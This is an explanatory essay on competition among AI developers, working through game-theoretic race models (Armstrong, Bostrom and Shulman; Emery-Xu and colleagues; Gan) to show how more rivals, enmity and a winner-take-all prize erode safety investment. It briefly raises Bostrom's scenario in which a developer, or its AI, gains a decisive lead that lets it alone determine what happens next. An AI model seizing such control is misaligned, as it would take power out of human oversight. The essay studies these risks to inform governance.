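# Competition to build advanced AI, its effect on safety work, and how the benefits might be shared

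## Why speed, safety and the sharing of gains are one problem

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each wants to build a better one before the others do. Some aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people in nearly every field. Such competition is a race when finishing first brings a large advantage, so that each competitor gains from moving faster.

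Making a powerful AI system safe takes time and money, so a developer that spends them may lose the race to one that doesn't. If the winner's system then does great harm, most of the victims will be people who had no part in building it. How hard developers compete depends on what the winner gets and what remains for everyone else, so deciding how to make AI safe also involves deciding who should profit from it.

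### Who competes, and for what

Four American companies lead in December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Martin listed these four in September in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese survey of the same four, notes that xAI has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard from late November, puts Anthropic's yearly revenue rate at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, values each company at well over a trillion dollars, and counts $895 billion and $750 billion in their respective computing commitments.

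China has more competing developers than the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers (one fewer than Martin) and a changing group of dozens in China. The best-known Chinese specialists are DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. They compete at home with much larger companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), the three specialists together earn about $2 billion a year, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, yet DeepSeek planned to spend some 50 billion yuan within half a year and raise as much again. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, says Chinese developers are building ever larger models at lower cost despite American restrictions.

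The companies' most immediate incentive is money. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the world will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. The leading developers have to make a profit on that investment, so they need to stay ahead of competitors and keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often more cheaply.

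Being early can also make it easier to stay ahead, which economists call a first-mover advantage. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda on how institutions should handle the technology, describes one way this could work. A better system attracts more customers, whose data make it better still. Serving one more customer costs little once the system exists, so a few firms may end up with most of the market. With superintelligence the advantage could be far larger. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider cases in which the first developer, or its AI, gains so decisive a lead that it alone determines what happens next. They claim that this is more likely with superintelligence than with familiar technologies, but not that it is likely.

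The two governments have their own aims. In a September 2026 post quoted by Mills, President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow the technology down. Beijing's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The possibility of military power underlies these aims. Dafoe lists intelligence, cyber-operations and command and control among the things AI could change, and adds that belief in a military advantage alone could be enough to start a heavily funded race. Similarly, Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one.

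The public can also benefit from speed. Bostrom and his co-authors think a good policy should deliver reasonably quick progress, partly because people alive today would like to enjoy the medicines and wealth that advanced AI might bring, and some of them will die before those benefits arrive. A race is a problem when it pushes developers to go faster than they, or the rest of us, would choose on reflection.

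### What safety investment consists of

Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time a developer devotes to making its systems less likely to cause harm. It includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, checking that it behaves as intended when someone tries to trick it, working out what its internal calculations are doing, and making sure that people can correct it or switch it off. It can also include running a slower or more limited system than the developer could have released.

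Almost all safety work uses resources that capability work also needs. Chips running safety tests can't train the next model at the same time. The researchers who understand a model well enough to find its faults are often the people who could make it stronger. An extra month of testing delays a product's release while a rival's is already on sale. Bostrom and colleagues name three things a race tends to reduce: safety research itself, the willingness to wait while staff install and test controls, and the use of any control that takes extra computing power or makes the system perform worse.

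How much this matters depends on how much safety costs, and nobody knows. Dafoe sorted the opinions he met into three rough bands. Preventing catastrophe would add perhaps 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a system on the easy view, 10 to 100 per cent on the middle view, and more than 100 per cent on the hard view. Even a fierce competitor might pay an extra 5 per cent, but a careful developer that paid an extra 100 per cent could fall a long way behind. Some of the safety work may also be possible only once the system is finished, when the pressure to release it is strongest.

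Commercial incentives may well be enough to make AI developers prevent ordinary faults, just as no company wants to build a bridge that falls down. Dafoe notes that some people expect these incentives to make developers careful about safety in general, if not now then after a few accidents have brought lawsuits, regulation and angry customers. He points out that this assumes accidents the world can recover from will come before any it can't.

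### Two developers and one table

An example shows how sensible choices can lead to a bad result. Suppose developers A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, which goes to whoever finishes first. Each can be careful or hurry. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one hurries, it wins. A careful winner's system is safe, but a hurried winner's system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, in which case nobody collects the prize and each developer loses something of its own worth 100, such as its existing business. The numbers are illustrative. Each cell in the table gives the average result for A and then for B.

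| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | −20, 60 |
| **A hurries** | 60, −20 | 20, 20 |

If only one developer hurries, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning 100 and a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which it loses 100, so its expected payoff is 60. The careful developer wins nothing but loses 100 in the same disaster, so its expected payoff is −20. If both hurry, each has a 40 per cent chance of winning 100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 100, so its expected payoff is 20.

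If B is careful, A gets 50 by being careful and 60 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets −20 by being careful and 20 by hurrying. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both hurry and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each by both being careful (the top left-hand corner of the table). This outcome is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. It can happen even if neither developer is reckless or ill-informed.

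Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, and Martin thinks the leading companies see their position much like this. He writes that even as their leaders called for slower development in September 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Investors' reactions also discouraged slowing down, as AI shares fell that week.

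The table also leaves out everyone else, such as a bystander who would lose 100 in a disaster and has no claim on the prize. Whenever either developer hurries, the bystander stands to lose 20 on average, but neither developer counts that loss. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to others that the person acting does not take into account. Dafoe treats the main dangers of advanced AI as externalities that are awkward to deal with because they may be extreme, are hard to predict, and cross both borders and generations. Externalities can also be good, as when a new medicine helps people who never paid its inventor. Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging developers for the risks they impose, while ignoring the benefits they spread, could leave incentives worse than before.

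### Why the division of the prize changes the speed

So far the winner has taken everything. Suppose instead that both developers have made a binding promise that the winner will pay the loser a share *s* of the prize, and write *P* for the prize's size. Two careful developers still expect half the prize each, because each is as likely to pay as to receive. A developer that hurries past a careful rival wins for certain but keeps only (1 − *s*)*P*, and it still carries the average loss of 20 from a possible disaster. Its gain from hurrying is therefore

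0.8(1 − *s*)*P* − 20 − 0.5*P* = (0.3 − 0.8*s*)*P* − 20.

With no sharing and a prize of 100, a developer gains 10 by hurrying, as in the table. If the prize rises to 1,000, the gain rises to 280, because the developer's own possible loss stays the same. If the winner must hand over a quarter of the prize, hurrying loses 10 when the prize is 100 but still gains 80 when it is 1,000. Once the share reaches 37.5 per cent, no prize is large enough to make hurrying past a careful rival worthwhile. Developers thus have more reason to hurry when the prize is larger and the split is more unequal, so the division of the gains affects safety, whatever one thinks about justice.

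Sharing gives a developer less reason to be careful if it expects its rival to hurry. In this example, such a developer does better by hurrying too whenever the share is below a half. With a quarter shared and a prize of 100, both being careful is now an equilibrium, but so is both hurrying. Which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race between states to build superintelligence is already a trust dilemma of this sort, not a prisoner's dilemma, because racing itself carries grave risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. The table shows the same pattern if hurrying is dangerous enough. If the chance of disaster is 40 per cent and nothing is shared, hurrying past a careful rival yields 20, while taking care yields 50. A government that believed this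 would have good reason to hold back, provided it also believed that the other side agreed.

A harder problem is that the calculations treat the prize as something like money, when some of what the competitors want can't be split. Bostrom concedes that many people care about rank, and that if several of them each want to be the richest person alive, no fortune is large enough to satisfy them all. Military superiority is similar, since a state can have it only if its rivals don't. A promise to share profits should reassure a company that fears ruin more than a founder who wants to be first or a government that fears defeat. How strong each of these motives is in the actual race is an open question, and the effect of sharing profits depends heavily on the answer.

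The argument from justice starts from the same externality. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She still bears part of the risk from the creation of superintelligence, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. Their argument rests only on the premise that people who impose a risk on others owe them something for it, so someone who doesn't think incomes should be equal can still accept it. It also applies to more people than the deal between A and B, which would pay the loser of the race but give the girl nothing.

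### Where the question comes from

The link between these two arguments goes back largely to Bostrom's 2014 book. He defined a race dynamic as a situation in which one project fears being overtaken by another, and he drew on a mathematical model that he and two colleagues had published the year before. In the model's worst case, where all teams are equally capable, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, and the equilibrium is for every team to spend nothing on safety. One of the ways he listed to ease this pressure was to give teams a stake in each other's success. A team that would lose everything it cares about by coming second will take whatever risk it must to get ahead, but teams have less reason to fight over whose project succeeds if everyone would benefit equally. Bostrom supported this with reasoning about incentives and had no data on how real developers respond. His practical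 suggestions included a moral norm that superintelligence should serve all of humanity, and a "windfall clause" by which firms would promise in advance to give away profits above a very high threshold.

Four years later Dafoe turned the concern into a research programme. He separated AI safety, which deals with how to build the systems, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions around the people who build them, including their incentives and the time they have. The distinction matters because a technical result can only show how to make a system safe. It can't make a hurried developer use the method, especially one that takes three months, and it doesn't determine who gets the money afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues divide their own goal for AI safety in the same way, into techniques that work without excessive cost or delay and conditions that encourage developers to use them.

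Dafoe's agenda also covers how to share the gains. He thought it might be easier to commit to redistributing future wealth while nobody yet knew who would hold it. Since both the benefits of safe development and the harm from unsafe development could be vast, he called it foolish to squabble over relative gains if doing so made safe development less likely. He placed these questions under "ideal governance", which he called the least developed part of the document and of the field.

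## The basic model: how teams trade safety for a better chance of winning

The earlier example had two developers who could only be careful or hurry. In reality there are more than two, they vary in skill, and each can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes all of this in a small mathematical model, which Bostrom drew on for his 2014 book. Later researchers have extended the model and disputed parts of it, but they have generally kept its central trade-off, in which a team improves its chance of winning by accepting a higher chance of disaster.

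### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources. *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. (In the earlier example *s* was a share of the prize, but from here on it means safety.) Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't reduce this risk, because only the winner's AI can do harm.

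A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse a rival's safe win is for the team than its own. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

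Enmity doesn't require hatred, though. In the earlier example, only money was at stake. The winner got 100, the loser of a safe race got nothing, and a disaster cost each developer 100. Losing to a rival was therefore halfway between winning and disaster, so *e* = 0.5.

The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that abandons all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If μ is 10, that lets it overtake only rivals that were slightly ahead. If μ is 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on precautions, and as μ approaches 0 the teams give up safety altogether.

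### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research in 2013. Groups knew what people and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since every team is in the same position, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

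Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished behind its best rival by less than ε. Its capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is then worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, and the expected gain is *es*ε/μ. The cut also has a cost. In the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, an expected loss of ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

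*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ/(*en*) is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety and there is no risk. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

With enmity *e* = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises it to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk to zero for two teams but only to 60 per cent for five.

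Extra teams make things worse because a team that will probably lose seldom has to live with the danger of its own system, so it has little reason to hold back. The gain from cutting corners, *es*/μ, stays the same because it doesn't depend on the number of teams, *n*.

This also hurts the teams themselves. With two teams and *e* = 1, each team has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner then has a 50% chance of a disaster, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. It would be 0.5 if both chose complete safety. This is the same trap as in the two-developer table.

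### When teams know their own strength, or everyone's

Next, suppose that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A strong team can afford more safety than a weak one, so *s* now depends on *x*. The team wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Cutting safety by ε raises this probability by

ε(*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻² / [(1 − *s*′(*x*))μⁿ⁻¹],

where *s*′(*x*) is how quickly safety rises with capability. That term appears because stronger teams spend some of their advantage on precautions, which brings the scores closer together and lets a small cut overtake more rivals. We multiply by *es*, the value of winning instead of losing, and set the result equal to the cost, ε(*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

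*e*(*n* − 1)*s*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *s*′(*x*)).

The solution is a straight line, *s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. For two teams with *e* = 1, it is *x*/2. The most capable team still always wins, so the risk of disaster is higher when the winner is less capable. If μ = 2, the better of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, giving an average safety of 2/3 and a 33 per cent chance of disaster.

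Finally, suppose that everyone's capability is public, and let Δ be the leader's advantage over the second team. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, *s*. It would then get at most *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it accepts defeat. Overtaking isn't worth it if *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

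For example, if *e* = 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. To win, the second team would have to lower its safety below 0.2, and its expected payoff would then be less than 0.2. Losing is better, because it gives the team half of 0.4, or 0.2. If the lead is zero, the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the lead is too small for complete safety in three races out of four, and the overall chance of disaster is 42 per cent.

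The table gives the risk of disaster for several combinations, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | *e* | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
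| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

### More rivals, more enmity, more knowledge

Neither greater enmity nor a smaller μ ever makes the race safer in this model. In most of the table, adding teams also increases the danger, and the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues called the effect of knowledge surprising. A team without this information can't find out that it is so weak that it must take risks to win, or that a rival is close behind, so it chooses its precautions for an average race.

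The first of two exceptions concerns the comparison between private and public knowledge. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, public knowledge is safer when μ is 1 but more dangerous when μ is 5, and the formulas give a switch at a μ of about 1.67. When each team knows only its own capability, a risky winner must be a weak team, so all the others must be weaker still. The chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as the range of capabilities grows. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from the second team being close behind the leader, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

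The other exception is that extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. The same change more than doubles the risk when capabilities are public.

Armstrong and colleagues drew some practical advice from the model. Developers could build trust, share discoveries or agree on common aims, which lowers *e*. They could also merge, which lowers *n* as well. Funders could favour lines of research in which recklessness gains little, although the technology itself largely determines μ. Keeping capabilities secret may make a hostile race safer, but it also makes it harder to build the trust that would reduce the hostility. When the model appeared in a journal in 2016, they qualified their summary,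 saying the model would be a guide to safer development if its results held up in more realistic models.

### What changes when luck can decide the race

At least one result doesn't fully hold up. In the original model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a thousandth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this a strong assumption, since research also depends on luck. They keep most of the model, with two states as the competitors, but let the one with the lower score win sometimes. If *k* = *c* − *s* is a state's score, the chance that A beats B is

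exp(*mk*ᴬ) / [exp(*mk*ᴬ) + exp(*mk*ᴮ)].

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when it is 5 and 98 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries using the same elements under other names. Technological uncertainty takes the place of *m* (more uncertainty means less decisiveness), and the size of the winner's advantage takes the place of *e*.

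Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one, and less so when researchers must search through many ideas for one that works. By that reasoning, the AI race is decisive if more computing power reliably produces a better system, and less so if the next big step needs a new idea.

Competitors cut fewer corners when doing so is less likely to win the race, so risk generally falls as *m* falls. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that know no one's capability and for states that know only their own. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher when *m* is extremely high than when it is near zero. In their simulations of this case, risk rises steeply with *m*, then declines slightly once *m* exceeds about 20.

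They also find that public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge, except in very decisive races. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. Even then the difference is small, and if *m* is infinite, the original formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent whether knowledge is public or private.

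Publishing capabilities has two opposite effects in either model. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, because the leader can afford to be careful and the laggard has little hope. States that turn out to be close compete harder. The new assumption changes how much harder. Take two states that know they are exactly level. In the original model neither spends anything on safety, because whichever goes slightly lower wins outright. With luck involved, a cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by only *m*ε/4. The gain is therefore *es* × *m*ε/4, and the cost is ε/2, since the state would have won half the time anyway. Setting these equal gives

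*s* = 2/(*em*).

With *e* = 0.9, safety in this dead heat is 0.22 when *m* is 10, 0.44 when *m* is 5, and complete when *m* is about 2.2 or lower. So the close races that made public knowledge dangerous are much less dangerous when luck matters more.

States that know only their own capability react more slowly to a fall in *m*. Much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they think they are probably behind. They can't tell whether the race is close, and a moderate fall in *m* barely changes their chances, so they keep taking risks. The result that total ignorance is safest still partly holds. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that total ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, although they doubt that real competitors are ever that ignorant.

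Whether disclosure helps therefore depends on *m*, which nobody can measure directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how confident the competitors are about the pace of progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible. The United States then greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If decisiveness rises like this as the finish approaches, disclosing capabilities could help early in a race and do harm near the end.

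Two of the paper's other historical cases show the effects of private and public knowledge. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of this buildup, but in the case of Sputnik it sped up competition. The satellite's launch in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. Both cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and neither shows how much safety anybody gave up. The missile case is also mostly about how many weapons each side built.

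In the original model, a losing team does no harm, but a developer in second place may also have a powerful and badly tested system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count towards overall safety, they find that competitors take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. With two states, *e* = 1, μ = 2 and no information, the original model gives complete safety. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally (and the higher score still always wins), both states choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk rises from zero to 50 per cent.

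### What a single choice leaves out

Both models leave out time, since each team chooses its safety level once and then the race ends. A real developer could be careless while its systems are weak and more careful as they become dangerous, or learn from a small accident. Armstrong and colleagues described a gradual process in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others, but they calculated only where it would end. They also listed several other omissions, including different levels of enmity between different teams and uncertainty about how safe a system is.

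Teams that choose only once can't respond to each other. None can offer to slow down if the others do, or speed up again because a rival broke its word. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that a model like this can't address whether competitors observe each other's moves or coordinate over time. This limits what we can conclude about the effects of information, because a team in the model can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how many corners to cut. In reality, it could also use that knowledge to check that the rival is keeping a promise.

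In the model, delay also does no harm. Some team always wins, and the prize is worth the same however long it takes, so complete safety has no downside for the world. We therefore can't use the model to weigh the benefit of a safer AI against the harm of getting new medicines years later.

The model also leaves out people outside the race, although they are easy to add. Enmity (*e*) compares what a team loses when a rival wins safely with what it loses in a disaster. It falls when the first loss shrinks or the second grows. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, address the first loss by having the winner promise to give away part of its profits. Counting the harm to outsiders increases the second. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, similarly point out that firms in their model would find it easier to hold back if they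 took account of losses to society.

The earlier example shows how large this effect can be. A developer lost 100 when a rival won safely and 200 in a disaster (the prize and its existing business, each worth 100), so enmity, *e*, was 0.5. With five such teams, μ = 1 and no information, the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Now suppose that every team also counted one bystander's loss of 100 as its own. Enmity would fall to 100/300, or one third, and the risk to 40 per cent. If every team counted three such bystanders, enmity would be 0.2 and they would all choose complete safety.

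## How the number of developers and the size of the prize affect speed

In the models described so far, a team chooses how careful to be, but it has no budget to divide and doesn't care when it finishes. Two economic models from 2026 account for both budgets and timing. We can use them to study how a race changes when more developers join or when the winner gets less.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

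In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. The trade-off is the same as before, except that putting resources into safety now also delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. For a lone firm, the only benefit of speed is getting AGI sooner, but a firm with four rivals also improves its chance of beating them. That improvement comes at the rivals' expense, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from it.

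In a much simpler example than theirs, a safe winner gets 100, the losers get nothing, and every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster. All the firms have equal resources. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is the fraction of its own resources that it spends on speed. In equilibrium, each of *n* firms spends (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1) of its resources on speed.

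| Firms | Spending on speed, and chance of disaster | Average result for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |

With more than three firms, each one expects to lose by taking part. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size in their model. The firms' expected payoff from reaching AGI is positive below that size and negative above it, but they race even when it is negative.

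The firms keep competing because quitting would protect nobody from a disaster caused by the others. If one of the four firms in the example left, the other three would still cause a disaster a quarter of the time, so the firm that left would lose 25 on average instead of 9. As Dziuda puts it in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some company heads warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may want industry-wide rules for selfish reasons, since a rule that binds everyone eases the pressure on each of them.

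Nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below its critical size. In the example, the critical size rises from three firms to four if each firm loses 50 instead of 100 in a disaster, and to six if each loses 25. A founder who thinks a disaster is unlikely, or that his company would survive one, will think the race is worth winning even if others consider it a trap.

The critical size matters for policy because it determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make the AGI safer because they put some of the extra resources into safety, but with many firms it makes the AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore improve safety when there are many firms and reduce it when there are few. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

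Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also examine ways for a firm to commit to a slower pace, and a cautious public project that competes with the private ones. Either can lead the other firms to slow down. Each of these policies improves welfare only under some conditions.

### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the length of a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers choose, so a slower developer has more of it when it reaches each later stage. Halving the share spent on capabilities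 from 50 to 25 per cent therefore lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.1.

Delay both reduces and adds to the danger. The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it hasn't happened yet. Safety researchers learn more when they have more time, and in Gan's baseline an extra year of their work cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. But a slower developer also spends more months running dangerous systems. *V*, the value of a month, is the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the whole period. In the baseline *V* is high when research is fast and falls as research slows, so a developer slows down until *V* no longer makes up for what the developer loses from a month's delay.

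That cost depends on four quantities. *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a gain is worth if it comes a month later. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. It corresponds to decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, but applies to arrival dates instead of scores. π is the prize's share of everything the developers will own at the end, including what each keeps whether or not it wins.

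Suppose one of *N* equal developers speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner. Only its own system becomes more dangerous, so the industry's total hazard rises by *V*/*N*. In return the developer gains *r* by having everything a month earlier. It also wins more often. Its chance of winning was 1/*N*, and a month's head start raises that by κ(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). As a fraction of all that the developer expects to own, the improvement is worth κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. In equilibrium the cost equals the gain:

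*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*,

and multiplying by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, the prize is three times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. If each keeps 1, the prize is 3, and each expects 1 plus a third of 3, or 2. A month's head start raises a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35 per cent. This is worth 0.05, or 2.5 per cent of what the developer expects. Multiplying by *N*, the number of developers, gives 7.5 per cent, which is κ.

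The full requirement is about 8.3 per cent a month and has three parts. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. The hazard externality adds 0.50, because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5.

A common rule sets the same research share for every developer, so they all arrive together and nobody's odds change. The rule also includes the whole hazard, so the condition is *V* = *r*, or 0.25 per cent. A racing developer therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as a common rule would require.

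### Two developers, three developers and a smaller prize

The table gives Gan's results for several versions of the race.

| | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
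| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The row for three racing developers is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario, then chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on research. The other rows show what follows if that starting point is right.

Each added developer increases the pressure on all of them not to wait. A developer will wait a month only if that month is worth at least 5.0 per cent with two developers, 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four. With four, research takes everything except the 5 per cent for safety, leaving nothing for customers. This is hard to believe of companies that depend on their customers' money, but the model leaves out revenue from services.

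Unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan gives each new developer its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed total. He also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If each extra developer instead adds its own hazard, the pressure on each one peaks at three developers and then eases slightly. The overall risk still rises with each developer from one to five, because the number of dangerous systems grows. More developers therefore mean more risk in both models, though not always for the same reason.

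The size of the prize matters as much as the number of developers. If the prize shrinks from three times what each developer keeps to the same amount as each keeps, research falls from 50 to 8.4 per cent, the period lengthens to about 29 months, and the risk falls to 49 per cent. If the prize grows to nine times what each keeps, research rises to the 95 per cent limit and the risk to 81 per cent. Only the part of the prize that depends on winning gives developers a reason to hurry, so a binding promise to divide half of the original prize equally among the three developers would also reduce the risk to 49 per cent.

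A common rule reduces risk far more, but development then takes 69 months, more than four years longer than in the race. If the delay is limited to a year, the best common rule still leaves a 47 per cent risk. Gan's rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and leaves out the public. The public would lose from both catastrophe and delay, so including them could favour either an even slower pace or a faster one.

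### How much of the danger comes from the prize

In Gan's model, racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with a common rule. Gan tries to divide this increase between the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, but the share attributed to each depends on which he removes first.

If a lottery awards the prize, speed no longer helps anyone win it. The risk then falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap, so by this measure the contest appears to be nearly the whole problem. If each developer instead counts all the hazard from its own research but still competes for the prize, a month must be worth 2.75 per cent (0.25 from discounting and 2.5 from the contest), research falls to 3.1 per cent and the risk falls to 33 per cent. Removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap.

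Both figures are correct because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard in effect triples the weight of everything it gains by hurrying, including its better odds of winning. The two figures average 65 per cent, but I'm wary of any single number.

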